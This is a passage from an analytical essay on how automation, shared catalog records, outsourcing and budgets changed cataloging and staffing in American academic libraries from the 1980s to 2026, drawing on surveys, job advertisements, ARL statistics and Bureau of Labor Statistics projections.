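Ohio State University reorganized its cataloging department and kept most of the work in the library. In early 1995 the department had about 60 librarians and support staff. Five years later it had 18, plus ten half-time student assistants. These figures come from *Copy cataloguers and their changing roles at the Ohio State University Library* (2001) by El-Sherbini, who headed the department and helped plan the changes.

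The drop of 42 includes both transfers to other departments and lost posts, and El-Sherbini does not separate the two. A study of PromptCat had found good records for many of the western-language books that came on approval plans, so the library moved simple copy cataloging and some of the copy catalogers to the acquisitions department. Special collections became a separate department. The library also stopped filling vacant librarian posts in cataloging, and eliminated some copy cataloging posts when the people in them moved to higher ones.

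Support staff took over much of the original cataloging, and graduate students handled languages such as Arabic, Japanese and Greek. Librarians spent more time on training, supervision and policy. Copy catalogers who took on harder work moved into higher-graded posts, unlike many support staff elsewhere, who had gained new duties without higher pay.

Ohio State's library did use a contractor for Slavic books. Its Slavic cataloger had resigned in 1993, and 25,000 titles were waiting to be cataloged. From November 1994 to September 2000, OCLC's TechPro staff cataloged 2,508 of them. Over the same period, the library's graduate assistants, students and other staff cataloged 34,952 Slavic titles, old and new, about a fifth of them from scratch. *Outsourcing of Slavic cataloguing at the Ohio State University libraries* (El-Sherbini, 2002) compares the cost of an original record from TechPro with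 the cost of one from the library's own staff.

| | 1994 | 2000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ohio State's own staff | $56.32 | $17.03 |
| TechPro, including the library's costs of using it | $34.71 | $36.67 |

The $17.03 figure depends on El-Sherbini's assumption that original cataloging accounted for 65 per cent of the staff cost. If it had accounted for the whole staff cost, each original record would still have cost only about $26. The number of original records is also an estimate, and a much lower number would narrow the gap.

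TechPro's price barely changed, while the library's own cost fell by more than two-thirds. The library had stopped searching for the same book twice and given every cataloger a workstation. It had also moved the work from a librarian, who had committees to attend and articles to write, to graduate assistants on $10,200 a year and students on about $5 an hour. TechPro was cheaper than a professional in 1994, but by 2000 it had to compete with student labor. Ohio State could benefit from that labor because it still had a department that could train and supervise the students.

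### The argument over outsourcing

The American Library Association debated outsourcing in the years after the Hawaii contract. A task force wanted it to oppose handing core services to for-profit companies. The association did not adopt the proposed wording, but commissioned a study from Texas Woman's University, which it received in 2000, according to its *ALA Policy on Outsourcing and Privatization*. The researchers found no evidence that outsourcing in itself had harmed library services or management. They attributed the problems to poor planning, contracting and contract management.

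That explanation fits much of what went wrong in Hawaii. But a finding of no evidence is only as reliable as the studies behind it. *Outsourcing library technical services* (Sweetland, 2001) found the research thin, with only patchy evidence that outsourcing saved time or money and some data to support fears about quality. In 2001 the American Library Association adopted a policy against shifting "policymaking and management oversight" of public libraries to for-profit companies, but the policy did not oppose buying catalog records (reprinted in American Library Association, *Keeping Public Libraries Public*, 2011).

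The case for contracting out cataloging was strongest where a library could not reasonably do the work itself. Libby and Caudle describe a community college campus in Colorado, with one full-time librarian, that got good records from a contractor at a reasonable price but could no longer rush the cataloging of a topical book or add headings for local readers. Larger libraries could use contractors to catalog in languages their staff didn't know, or to clear a backlog without creating permanent posts.

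Hirshon argued more broadly that cataloging was not one of a library's core activities. Clare Dunkle, a critic, doubted that catalog records could be essential to a library if making them was not. Rick Block warned that a library that outsourced all its cataloging would find it hard to rebuild its department or change contractors. It could also lose the ability to judge the contractor's work. At Ohio State, a graduate assistant who worked on Slavic books spent three hours a month spot-checking TechPro's records. A library without such a person might not recognise bad records, even though it would still have the authority to reject them.

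Contractors also depended on a database that other libraries' catalogers maintained. Daniel CannCasciato asked what would happen to NACO, the shared file of agreed names, if libraries judged everything by its financial return. One advantage of contractors, according to El-Sherbini, was that they spent no time submitting names to NACO. This kept the customer's bill down, but other libraries then had to establish those names themselves or do without them.

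### A few companies supply the systems

Libraries also buy the software that holds their records. An integrated library system combines ordering, cataloging, lending and the public catalog. Many academic libraries have replaced theirs with a library services platform, a newer kind of system that runs over the internet and also manages electronic subscriptions. The latest edition of Marshall Breeding's annual market survey, Library Technology Guides' *Library Systems Report 2026* (2026), gives these figures for the main platforms.

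| Platform | Company | New contracts, 2025 | Total installations |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alma | Clarivate | 85 | 2,835 |
| WorldShare Management Services | OCLC | 39 | 817 |
| FOLIO | EBSCO | 35 | 343 |
| FOLIO | Index Data | 13 | 41 |

Alma has 70 per cent of these installations. Its share of all academic libraries is smaller, because many still use older systems and some may run FOLIO without either company. Clarivate also owns Innovative, whose systems serve mostly public libraries, and sells research databases to the same customers. Constellation Software owns SirsiDynix and five smaller suppliers. Breeding thinks the long run of mergers is nearly over, because few companies are left to buy. American Libraries' *2026 Library Systems Briefing* (2026) predicts that more libraries will buy bundles from one vendor, whose products increasingly include AI features.

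A library using a proprietary system such as Alma can inspect and correct its own records and adjust many settings, but it cannot read or rewrite the underlying program. Koha, which is popular with public and smaller academic libraries, and FOLIO are open source, so anyone may examine and change their code. The Library of Congress recently completed its move to FOLIO. Many libraries still pay a vendor to host and support open-source software, and some packages include proprietary parts, but a library can change its support company without changing its system.

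Replacing a library system is slow and expensive. Wright State University moved to Clarivate's Ex Libris system in 2025, after more than thirty years on its old one. The move took two years of planning, testing and data transfer, and every employee had to learn the new system, according to Wright State University Libraries' *New Library System* (2025). OhioLINK, Ohio's academic library consortium, obtained the money for it.

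Few libraries have moved from one modern platform to another. Georgia's public university libraries chose FOLIO in 2023 to replace Alma at 26 institutions, but they did not make the switch planned for December 2025 and are staying with Alma. A Chilean university that left Alma for FOLIO in 2022 is returning to Alma. However, five of the first nine American public libraries to adopt OCLC's Wise system have since chosen another system.

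Libraries can also face limits on where they send their catalog records. Baker & Taylor, the company in the Hawaii dispute, ran a cataloging service called BTCat that competed with OCLC's. In April 2025 OCLC sued Baker & Taylor and a partner firm, Bridgeall Libraries, alleging that they had misused records from OCLC's database and enticed OCLC subscribers to break their contracts. Baker & Taylor's bankruptcy ended the case against it and closed BTCat, so libraries that had chosen BTCat as an alternative to OCLC had to find another. OCLC's case against Bridgeall continues.

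## New duties and professional identity, 1985 to 2020

By the mid-1990s, support staff and contractors did much of the cataloging that academic librarians had once done. The librarians who stayed in cataloging departments kept some of it and took on supervision, policy-making, database work and shifts at the reference desk. Reference librarians, who help readers find information, also lost routine work when readers began to search databases for themselves, and many took up teaching.

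### What catalogers said they did

In *Catalogers in Academic Libraries* (1998), Buttlar and Garcha asked catalogers which of 67 activities they did in 1987, 1992 and 1997. They surveyed a random sample of 500 catalogers in the American Library Association's technical services division and received 271 usable replies. The table gives the percentage of respondents who did each activity at all.

| | 1987 | 1997 |
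|---|---:|---:|
| Assigning subject headings | 90.5 | 93.2 |
| Copy cataloging | 71.6 | 68.2 |
| Supervising support staff | 66.5 | 78.1 |
| Designing cataloging policies | 58.6 | 77.7 |
| Maintaining the catalog database | 43.5 | 75.4 |
| Cataloging internet resources | 1.2 | 31.4 |
| Working at the reference desk | 37.5 | 47.0 |
| Teaching readers to use the library | 24.9 | 31.7 |

Nearly all the catalogers still chose subject headings in 1997. Two-thirds still did copy cataloging, although three-quarters saw a trend towards giving support staff higher-level cataloging. Most new duties were therefore added to the old ones. One respondent wrote that catalog librarians were "spending more of their time managing the system and less time cataloging", but the survey cannot confirm this because it measured how many people did each task, not how long they spent on it.

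Respondents also had to remember what they had done ten years earlier. About 170 answered for 1987 and about 265 for 1997, probably because many had not yet become catalogers in 1987. Those who were already catalogers in 1987 were ten years further into their careers by 1997, so some of the increase in supervision may reflect promotions.

*Changing roles of cataloguers in British academic libraries* (Garcha and Buttlar, 1999) reported a similar survey in England. Half of the institutions had fewer professional staff than before, and half of the respondents headed their departments. But the libraries averaged 4.5 professional catalogers each, so if each had one department head, heads would make up only about 22 per cent of professional catalogers. The survey probably included too many heads to give a fair picture of ordinary catalogers. In the American survey, too, just over half of the respondents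 were heads, though nearly a third of the libraries had only one professional cataloger, who may have run the department by default.

### What employers advertised for

Job advertisements do not rely on memory, because employers wrote them at the time. However, they show what an employer wanted, and the person hired might lack some of the skills listed or do different work.

Many writers had predicted that automation would turn catalogers into managers. Xu took forty random issues of the magazine *American Libraries* from 1971 to 1990 and found 574 advertisements for full-time posts in academic libraries, 262 for catalogers and 312 for reference librarians. The table shows how often these advertisements included supervisory or administrative duties.

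| | 1971–75 | 1976–80 | 1981–85 | 1986–90 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cataloger advertisements | 22 | 43 | 77 | 120 |
| With supervisory duties | 50% | 28% | 44% | 40% |
| Reference advertisements | 21 | 64 | 72 | 155 |
| With supervisory duties | 33% | 28% | 17% | 15% |

The share for catalogers shows no significant trend. From 1981 catalogers were clearly more likely than reference librarians to have such duties, largely because the share for reference librarians had fallen. Xu found that the share of ordinary cataloging posts, excluding heads of department and other administrators, that involved supervision rose from about 8 per cent in the early 1970s to more than 30 per cent in the late 1980s. The first figure comes from fewer than 22 advertisements, but the increase fits what catalogers told Buttlar and Garcha. Libraries that gave copy cataloging to support staff needed someone to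 train them and check their work.

Kenneth Furuta had studied twenty years of advertisements for catalogers in the same magazine, covering all types of library, and published the results in 1990. Xu reports that the data neither supported nor refuted the claim that automation had reduced the need for catalogers, and that Furuta doubted their future lay in administration. But Beile and Adams (2000), in *Other Duties as Assigned*, say the study found that automation and the shared networks had helped to reduce the number of catalogers. Xu's reading is safer, because the advertisements covered only a small part of the jobs that libraries filled in the 1970s, and a fall in advertisements could also mean that fewer catalogers were leaving.

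*The Trending Academic Library Job Market* (Triumph and Beile, 2015) compared 957 job advertisements from 2011 with studies of advertisements from 1988 and 1996. In technical services, which include cataloging, the share of posts with administrative duties fell from 46 per cent in 1988 to 35 per cent in 1996 and 27 per cent in 2011. This count covered posts such as department head and assistant head, so it might miss a cataloger who supervised two assistants. The technical services category had also changed, since the later studies treated electronic services separately and the 2011 figures included many archivists. Even so, the decline counts against the prediction that most catalogers would become managers.

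The share of technical services advertisements that required or preferred a foreign language also fell, from 37 per cent in 1988 to 17 per cent in 2011. Among advertisements for catalogers, the share in 2011 was still 41 per cent, so the overall drop came at least partly from the growth of other kinds of technical job.

The number of job-title categories rose from 12 in 1988 to 33 in 2011. The new titles included metadata librarian, for someone who describes digital material such as scanned photographs and data files. In 2011 there were 26 advertisements for metadata librarians and 46 for catalogers. Some metadata work was cataloging under a newer name, although it often used formats other than MARC.

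Job advertisements can also make a skill seem to disappear when it has become universal. In the 1990s, employers began to ask for computer skills in broad terms instead of naming particular systems. Lynch and Smith, in *The Changing Nature of Work in Academic Libraries* (2001), think employers did this because they now expected every graduate to have computer skills.

### From searching to teaching

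In the late 1970s, reference librarians began to search commercial databases for readers through services such as DIALOG. Searches required special commands, so readers depended on librarians to do them. In 1980, Nielsen's *Online bibliographic searching and the deprofessionalization of librarianship* discussed whether librarians might lose their professional standing because of new technology. From the mid-1980s, databases on CD-ROM let readers search for themselves. By 1988, seven out of eight academic libraries in an OCLC survey had at least one CD-ROM product.

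Readers still needed to know which database to use and how to search it well. Xu found the first reference advertisement that mentioned teaching in 1978, and by 1990 teaching appeared in 19 of 35. Lynch and Smith studied 220 advertisements for academic library posts of all kinds in the March issues of *College & Research Libraries News* for 1973, 1983, 1988, 1993 and 1998. Neither of the two reference advertisements from 1973 mentioned teaching, but all sixteen from the 1990s did. Both samples are small in the early years, but they come from different publications and agree, so employers' growing demand for teaching is one of the better-supported findings in this literature.

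Lynch and Smith also found that posts combining duties such as reference, cataloging and choosing books rose from 14 per cent of advertisements in 1983 to 32 per cent in 1998. They believe jobs were becoming broader and more complex, but acknowledge that libraries may have combined posts to save money.

Job advertisements can understate how much reference work catalogers do. Xu found that few cataloger advertisements before 1991 asked for work outside cataloging. Yet more than a third of the catalogers in Buttlar and Garcha's survey said they had worked at the reference desk in 1987. Some had probably taken on this work after they were hired, so it would not have appeared in their job advertisements.

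The web let readers search without coming to the library. To study how librarians responded, management researchers Andrew Nelson and Jennifer Irwin read 199 articles that American librarians had written for one another over 22 years. Irwin explains in the University of Oregon's *Internet search engines drove U.S. librarians to redefine themselves* that many librarians had technical skills and had built searchable databases of their collections, but misjudged what internet searching could become.

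In the early articles, librarians dismissed search engines as a niche tool. In later ones, they left simple questions to search engines but claimed the work of interpreting results. Librarians then offered their expertise to the search companies, which proceeded without it. Finally, librarians worked on search tools for scholarly material and for their own collections. They had once seen themselves as the person with the best answer, but now they described their role as connecting readers with useful sources.

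According to the University of Oregon, Nelson argues that the case shows how people can shape the way a technology develops. But the search companies turned down the librarians' help, so librarians seem to have had more influence over their own role than over internet search. The articles are librarians' own accounts of their work, and those accounts may differ from what happened at the desk.

### Specialists without a library degree

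Some of the new work went to people who had not trained as librarians, but the advertisements suggest that this was rare. In Triumph and Beile's comparison, 98 per cent of advertisements required an accredited library degree in 1988, 91 per cent in 1996 and 90 per cent in 2011. Electronic services were the main exception. Lynch and Smith report that in 1996 employers asked for the degree in 76 per cent of these posts and 93 per cent of the others. By 2011 the figures were about 84 and 92 per cent, so electronic services posts appear to have become more likely to go to librarians.

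These studies probably undercount outsiders, because they took their advertisements mainly from library publications and job sites. Libraries would often have advertised elsewhere for a programmer or an accountant. Lynch and Smith also examined salary surveys of large research libraries from 1985 to 1998, which showed a growing share of professional staff without the degree. Each library decided whom to count as professional, so broader definitions could account for some of the growth. Some real growth is plausible, though, because research libraries were hiring more specialists in fields like computing and finance.

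One library that answered ARL's 2014 survey said that a human resources manager had replaced its personnel librarian and that its budget director now had a business degree. Most of its computing staff were IT professionals, although it still required a library degree for the head of the IT department. Automation helps to explain the computing posts, but the personnel and budget posts may have had more to do with the organisation's size and complexity.

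### Competition for work

In *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship*, Abbott (1998) argues that even law and medicine are never secure, because a licence does not protect an occupation when new knowledge changes its work or another occupation takes the work over. He rejects an older view among sociologists, who classed librarianship as a "semi-profession", along with nursing, teaching and social work, and expected such occupations to become full professions by acquiring schools, associations, licences and codes of ethics. He suspects that the label mainly separated women's occupations from men's.

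In Abbott's theory, a profession's jurisdiction over its work matters most. Technology and other social changes create and destroy tasks, and professions compete for the work. For example, psychiatrists took outpatients from neurologists in the early twentieth century, and lawyers and accountants fought over tax advice in the 1920s, with neither side winning. Professions also compete with expertise that people have built into things, such as legal forms and calculating machines, and into organisations, such as hospitals and large law firms. Abbott thought that things had mostly taken over the simplest work, while organisations could compete for work of any difficulty.

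In cataloging, librarians lost much of the work on ordinary books to support staff, who could rely on records from the shared networks. Catalogers in turn took on some of the work of systems staff, and gained more say over the data and over which product to buy. The share of Buttlar and Garcha's respondents who selected or set up catalog products rose from 39 per cent in 1987 to 64 per cent in 1997. But only 13 per cent were managing the introduction of new systems in 1997, and the share who did any programming stayed at about 5 per cent.

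Many of those people worked for vendors. Librarians had long depended on commercial publishers for indexes and reference books, but Abbott feared that the newer database companies had weaker ties to librarianship and might depend less on libraries as customers. A library could choose between these companies' products or refuse to pay, but the companies owned the databases and set the prices. The organisation that employed the librarians decided whether the library or its readers paid the fees.

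Teaching offered librarians a new area of professional work. In *Information literacy as professional legitimation*, O'Connor (2009) uses Abbott's theory to explain why librarians promoted information literacy, the ability to find and judge information. She argues that the need for professional status left school and academic librarians vulnerable at a time of change and forced them to look for a new field of expertise. The teaching could have served librarians' professional interests and still been useful to students.

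Abbott advised librarians to remain what he called a federated profession, a loose group of specialists with different credentials and a common orientation, as in engineering. Such a profession gives up its monopoly and has a less clear identity, but it can absorb rival specialists and usually has someone ready for a new kind of work. Libraries that hired computing staff without library degrees were doing something close to this. But Abbott warned that a profession can adapt successfully while the knowledge of individual members becomes outdated, and a cataloger whose post had been eliminated would gain little from a new metadata post elsewhere.

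Abbott's theory explains changes afterwards better than it predicts them. It can describe almost any outcome as jurisdiction won, lost or shared, and Abbott called his own forecasts speculation informed by theory. It is still useful because it directs attention to who takes over a task and who controls the tools, which a count of librarians' posts would not show.

### The argument over status

Roma Harris, who had criticised the networks' control over cataloging, thought librarians had helped cause their own losses. In *Librarianship: The Erosion of a Woman's Profession* (1992), she argued that anxiety about status had led a mostly female profession to neglect the skills and commitment to service that made it distinctive. She said librarians argued endlessly over titles and tried to make their occupation look less like women's work, when they should have valued that work on its own terms.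 One weakness of her proposal is that treating service as a female quality can reinforce the stereotype that kept such work poorly paid. But librarians could value service and cataloging skill without believing that either belongs to women.

Veaner, the administrator who wanted routine work to move to support staff, saw the same changes as progress. So did many of Buttlar and Garcha's respondents, who said that delegating copy cataloging gave them time for foreign-language books, difficult original cataloging and teaching. Lynch's earlier research gives this view some support. She scored how complex the work was in departments of large research libraries in the 1970s and 1980s and found that reference work was the least routine. But her scores were averages for whole departments, so they do not show that a cataloger who moved to the reference desk got a harder job.

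The figures for subject headings are evidence against the claim that catalogers had abandoned their core skills. Teaching also brought librarians into direct contact with readers, so it is hard to call it a retreat from service. Harris has a better case at the reference desk. One library told ARL that support staff covered the desk while librarians were on call. Yet librarians still described themselves as dedicated service professionals in the journal articles, email discussions and interviews that Hicks (2016) analysed. Many seem to have kept the ideal of service even where they spent less time at a public desk.

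There is less evidence about motives. Faculty status took some librarians away from cataloging, which fits Harris's argument. But only 43 per cent of the advertisements in Lynch and Smith's sample mentioned faculty status, and that share did not rise steadily between 1973 and 1998, while teaching and combined jobs became much more common. Tight budgets, new technology and the supply of shared records could have changed librarians' duties even if nobody had cared about status.

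These studies also provide little of the evidence about pay, recognition or benefits to readers needed to show that the new work was more valuable. Some catalogers expected to take on more duties without more pay, and one complained, "We are not recognized as we were twenty years ago". Buttlar and Garcha warned that people who combined several duties sometimes lacked the expertise to do all of them well. They surveyed people who were still catalogers in 1997, so the results leave out librarians who had lost cataloging posts or left the occupation in the previous ten years.

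## Staff numbers and job forecasts, 1965 to 2026

Annual statistics show library staff numbers falling, which a survey of working catalogers cannot show because it misses the posts that libraries have stopped filling. The longest continuous series in North America covers large research libraries. James Gerould collected figures from 1907–08 onwards, and the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) has collected them since 1961–62. The figures alone don't show how much of the change automation caused, because since 1965 libraries have also moved much of their collections online and faced rising subscription prices, often at the same time.

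### Catalogers in research libraries

Stanley Wilder's *Demographic Change in Academic Librarianship* (2003) uses ARL's salary records to follow professional jobs from the 1980s onward, after OCLC's first members had made their cuts. "Professional" in these records covers librarians and also specialists, such as programmers and personnel officers, who may have no library degree. The table shows the number of people in five of the larger job categories at ARL's university libraries.

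| | 1985 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference librarians | 1,382 | 1,917 | +39% |
| Catalogers | 1,215 | 880 | −28% |
| Subject specialists | 717 | 982 | +37% |
| Functional specialists | 499 | 1,344 | +169% |
| Other technical services librarians | 353 | 145 | −59% |

A functional specialist is an expert in a field such as computing, finance, personnel or preservation who does not run a department. In 1998, 61 per cent of the functional specialists hired by libraries went into systems analysis or programming.

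The combined number of catalogers and other technical services librarians fell by 35 per cent, even though the figures for 2000 include seven more libraries. ARL libraries hired 27 per cent more professionals in 2000 than in 1985, but 46 per cent fewer for cataloging and technical services, so a general shortage of money is a poor explanation for the decline.

Wilder considered whether fewer library school students had wanted to catalog, or whether libraries had tried to recruit catalogers and failed. He concluded instead that libraries had changed their priorities, because the fall was so large and lasted so long at so many of them. The most likely reasons for the change are shared records and the transfer of work to support staff, since both had reduced the number of books that needed a professional cataloger. ARL's records can't confirm this, because they list jobs but don't include managers'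 reasons for their decisions.

Wilder continued the series in ARL (2018). Catalogers and technical services librarians made up 26 per cent of new professional hires in 1986 and 8 per cent in 2015. The decline seemed to have levelled off by 2015, when catalogers' share of new hires equalled their share of existing staff for the first time. In every earlier survey their share of new hires had been smaller, so libraries were not replacing everyone who left.

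Libraries shrank cataloging mostly by leaving posts empty, so the people who lost most were those who might have started their careers there. The share of new professionals at ARL libraries who went into cataloging or other technical services fell from 36 per cent in 1980 to 12 per cent in 2000. The remaining catalogers were older, with 18 per cent under 40 in 2000, down from 40 per cent in 1986. By 2015, 30 per cent were 60 or over, and Wilder expected libraries to have trouble replacing their expertise when they retired.

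Reference librarians also fell as a share of new hires, from one in four in 1986 to just over one in ten in 2015. This may be largely a change of job title, since subject specialists now do much of the work that reference librarians once did. ARL reports that the two groups together made up almost the same share of hires in both years.

The growth was in what Wilder calls nontraditional jobs. In 1986, functional specialists were the only such group on his list, and they made up 9 per cent of new hires. By 2015, functional specialists, digital specialists and administrators made up 41 per cent of new hires. Forty per cent of the people hired into nontraditional jobs had no library degree, compared with 8 per cent of other new hires.

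Wilder's figures count the people libraries hired, so they are better evidence than job advertisements, which had suggested that such hiring was rare. Libraries are still adding specialisms. In Ithaka S+R's *Findings from the 2025 US Library Survey*, about a third of library leaders planned to hire staff for AI and machine learning roles.

### Support staff and professionals

The decline of cataloging did not reduce the number of professionals in research libraries. ARL reports that the median number of professionals at its member libraries has grown by about 1 per cent a year since 1985, which would add up to about 35 per cent over thirty years. The median library's total staff fell, entirely because it had fewer support staff and student assistants. In 1990 a typical ARL library had twice as many support staff as professionals, but by 2015 it had only 11 per cent more. Student staffing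 fell by a third between 2000 and 2015, and support staff fell by 27 per cent, apparently over the same years.

The gap also narrowed in ARL's annual statistics. The median library had 0.76 professionals per support staff member in 2011–12, 0.88 in 2013–14 and 0.92 in 2014–15. The mean had already passed 1 by 2013–14, because a few libraries employed several professionals per support staff member.

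ARL's figures show that the median library's total staff fell by only 0.1 per cent a year between 1991 and 2005. By 2008–09 it was 8 per cent below its 1991 level, double the shortfall of a year earlier, while student numbers had risen by 27 per cent. ARL's *Research Library Trends* (2012) reports that the median library went from 16 staff per thousand students in 1986 to fewer than 10 in 2011.

The number of professionals has continued to grow. Mian (2023), in *ARL Annual Salary Survey 2021*, counted 10,751 professionals at 117 university libraries, or about 92 each. ARL's 2024 edition counted 11,256 at 118 libraries, or about 95 each. The average per library grew by about 1.2 per cent a year, close to the earlier rate. But these are averages rather than medians, and ARL's membership changed slightly between the two surveys.

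Price (2024), in *Association of Research Libraries (ARL) Releases 2023 Salary Data and Statistics*, reports that 126 libraries had 32,179 full-time equivalent posts across all staff in 2023. These libraries employed 13,162 professionals, about 41 per cent of the total, compared with 39 per cent in 2015. The comparison is rough because the figure for professionals counts people, some of whom may work part-time, not full-time equivalents.

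Some libraries have gone much further. The University of Virginia Library had 165 professionals, 89 support staff and 39 student assistants in 2024. Professionals earned 76 per cent of all wages, according to the library's *ARL Statistics UVA FY2024* (2026).

### Academic libraries across the United States

Smaller academic libraries lost far more staff than ARL's members, which are large and comparatively rich. Mary Jane Petrowski of the Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL) compared federal surveys from 2012 and 2021 in an interview with Inside Higher Ed. The table shows the change in full-time equivalent staff by the highest degree each institution awards. The last row comes from adding up her figures for the four groups.

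| | Librarians | Other professionals | Support staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Associate | −31% | +13% | −54% |
| Bachelor's | −20% | +15% | −47% |
| Master's | −34% | +6% | −55% |
| Doctoral | +14% | +47% | −22% |
| All | −10% | +32% | −36% |

Support staff fell from 29,184 to 18,745. The 21.7 per cent fall described as national in the interview is for doctoral universities alone. The table leaves out student assistants because their numbers in the interview are identical for master's and doctoral institutions, probably because of a copying error.

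Several of these changes have little to do with how libraries worked. There were 342 fewer institutions in 2021 than in 2012. If each had employed six people besides students, roughly the 2024 median for academic libraries, their disappearance would account for about 2,000 of the 10,500 posts lost. Some master's universities may also have become doctoral universities, which would exaggerate the losses at master's universities and the gains at doctoral ones. The 2021 count came during the pandemic, when some libraries may have temporarily left posts empty.

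The 2012 survey was voluntary and about 85 per cent of libraries answered it, while the 2021 survey was compulsory. If nobody adjusted the earlier figures for the missing libraries, the real decline was larger than it appears. The federal government's general count of college employees also changed between the two surveys. For some years it combined academic librarians with curators and archivists, and since 2018 it has combined them with media collections specialists. Petrowski avoided this problem by using the library surveys.

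*The State of U.S. Academic Libraries* (Goek 2026) gives the most recent national figures, from ACRL's survey for 2023–24. The average academic library had 19.4 staff, but the median was 8, because a few large universities raise the average. Librarians made up 35 per cent of all staff, other professionals 12 per cent, support staff 27.6 per cent and student assistants 25.4 per cent, which works out at 0.79 support staff for each librarian. Petrowski's figures put that ratio at 1.21 in 2012 and 0.86 in 2021, so support posts do not seem to have recovered since the pandemic. However, Goek's figures are estimates from the 39.5 per cent of libraries that replied.

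Later changes will be harder to measure. ACRL's *2026 Top Trends in Academic Libraries* reports that the federal government retired its academic library survey after the 2024–25 collection. Colleges had to complete that survey to take part in student aid programmes, and the response rate was often above 99 per cent. ACRL's own survey is voluntary. Starting with the 2024 figures, ACRL has weighted the results to represent all academic libraries, so they cannot be compared directly with those from earlier years.

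### National counts and projections

Local governments employ 32 per cent of American librarians and public schools another 31 per cent, so most work outside universities, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Librarians and Library Media Specialists*, updated in August 2026. The table combines figures from that publication with those in the Bureau's *Library Technicians and Assistants*, from the same month.

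| | Jobs, 2025 | Projected jobs, 2035 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Librarians and media specialists | 142,300 | 145,900 | +3% |
| Library technicians | 72,800 | 68,100 | −6% |
| Library assistants | 89,500 | 83,800 | −6% |

Technicians and assistants together held 162,300 jobs in 2025, and the Bureau expects them to lose 10,400 by 2035. It says that libraries need fewer workers to help patrons because people use libraries less, and that tight budgets may limit hiring by local governments and schools. The Bureau does not mention automation, so it may understate the role of machines, since self-checkouts and sorters had made lending posts easier to cut in Toronto.

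The Bureau expects librarians to benefit from demand for children's activities, help with finding jobs and other events. The previous edition of its forecast, from August 2025, projected growth of 2 per cent and began with the public's declining interest in borrowing, which the new edition omits. A change of one percentage point over ten years is too small to show that prospects have improved.

Even as the number of library technicians and assistants falls, the Bureau expects about 23,100 openings a year for them, all to replace people who retire or move to other work. It expects about 12,600 a year for librarians. Technicians and assistants also earn less than librarians, with a median of $38,760 in 2025 compared with $68,270.

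Other federal data conflict with this picture. The Current Population Survey, which interviews a sample of households, showed the number of library professionals falling steeply up to 2015, while ARL's figures were rising. It also counted at least four professionals for every member of the support staff. ARL notes that the survey's estimates for library occupations fluctuate from year to year, and those for both groups fell by about 15 per cent in 2015 alone. It is safer to rely on employers' counts, because the survey's sample includes few library workers and many people in support posts may describe themselves as librarians.

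### Separating the causes

The clearest job loss from library automation was in professional cataloging, where the number of posts fell between 1985 and 2000. Libraries were hiring more professionals overall in those years, but they could copy shared catalog records and stopped filling the posts whose work those records replaced. Any other explanation would have to account for why cataloging shrank while reference work and computing grew.

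Automated cataloging is a much weaker explanation for the fall in total staff. OCLC's online system dates from 1971, but according to ARL, the median research library's staff fell gradually after 1990 and sharply only after 2005. By then most libraries had been copying catalog records for decades.

The move from print to digital collections fits that timing better. Automation sped up tasks such as producing catalog cards, but with electronic journals nobody has to unpack each issue, record its arrival, send a year's issues to the binder or reshelve the volume. Support staff had done much of this work. By 2024, 79.6 per cent of the items in American academic libraries were digital, according to Goek. Wilder attributes the loss of support posts both to networks and technologies that replaced repetitive work and to the migration of scholarship from print. He does not estimate how much each contributed,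 and staff totals alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

Falling use is a third possible cause, but it did not always reduce staff. Between 1991 and 2005, the number of reference questions at the median ARL library fell by 4.6 per cent a year, nearly halving, while total staff hardly changed. Librarians gave 3.3 per cent more group presentations each year, which probably took up some of the time freed by having fewer questions to answer. Falling use is also partly a result of technology, because a student who finds an article at home doesn't need to ask for it at the desk. When the Bureau attributes lost jobs to lower use, it may therefore be describing an indirect effect of computers that libraries did not buy.

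Budgets tightened even where spending grew. The table shows how spending by ARL's university libraries changed from 1998 to 2018 (ARL, 2020), before and after adjusting for the 54 per cent rise in consumer prices.

| | Before inflation | After inflation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Subscriptions and other ongoing purchases | +166% | +73% |
| One-time purchases, mainly books | +23% | −20% |
| Salaries | +46% | −5% |
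| Total spending | +68% | +9% |

Research libraries' budgets rose slightly in real terms, but their spending on salaries fell because subscriptions took so much of the money. The number of professionals was rising, so support staff must have absorbed most of the cut unless professional pay failed to keep up with inflation.

Automation and budget pressure also combined to reduce staff. Rising subscription costs gave libraries a reason to cut posts, and shared records let them do so while still cataloging. Wright State University might have kept the eleven posts it cut if either cause had been absent, so it makes little sense to attribute some of those cuts to automation and the rest to the budget.

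### How earlier forecasts turned out

F. W. Lancaster, who taught library science at the University of Illinois, made the best-known prediction about the future of libraries. In *Toward Paperless Information Systems* (1978), he described how scientists in 2000 might write, publish and read through computer terminals, with little need for paper or libraries to store it.

Lancaster was right that libraries would shift from paper to digital material. Digital material accounted for 93.2 per cent of recorded use in American academic libraries in 2024. That figure somewhat overstates the shift, because each download counts as a use and a student may download twenty articles in the time it takes to borrow and read one book. Paper has also lasted longer than he expected. The average doctoral university library still held 1.2 million physical items in 2024, or 41 per cent of its collection.

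His forecast was least accurate about the library itself. Electronic publishing might have let scientists bypass libraries, but publishers sold much of it through library subscriptions. These subscriptions now account for a third of academic libraries' spending. Librarians have to choose the products, negotiate the contracts and help people use them. Research libraries therefore employed more professionals as their collections became digital, though they employed fewer support staff.

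The Bureau of Labor Statistics report *Library Manpower* (1975) was more cautious. It forecast that demand for librarians would keep growing until 1985, but more slowly than in the 1960s. The cuts in OCLC members' cataloging departments did not contradict this forecast, because it covered the whole occupation. The number of professional staff in research libraries was still growing after 1985, which fits the direction of the forecast but is weak evidence that it was accurate.

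A later projection is easier to check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 138,200 librarians in 2016 and expected 150,600 by 2026, an increase of 9 per cent. In 2025 there were 142,300, so about a third of the expected increase had occurred with a year to go. Even this overstates the growth, because the Bureau's category now includes media collections specialists. The number of librarians under the original definition may not have grown at all. The earlier projection has missed by more than the 3 per cent growth the Bureau now projects, which is a reason to be wary of the new figure.

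Wilder was more successful when he predicted in ARL in 2018 that professionals would outnumber support staff within a few years if the trend continued. By 2024, librarians and other professionals made up 47.6 per cent of staff at doctoral universities and support staff 30.4 per cent, according to Goek. Many of these universities do not belong to ARL, but the gap is wide enough that the prediction has very likely come true for ARL's members too. His task was easier because he was forecasting only a few years ahead, from a trend that had already lasted twenty-five years.

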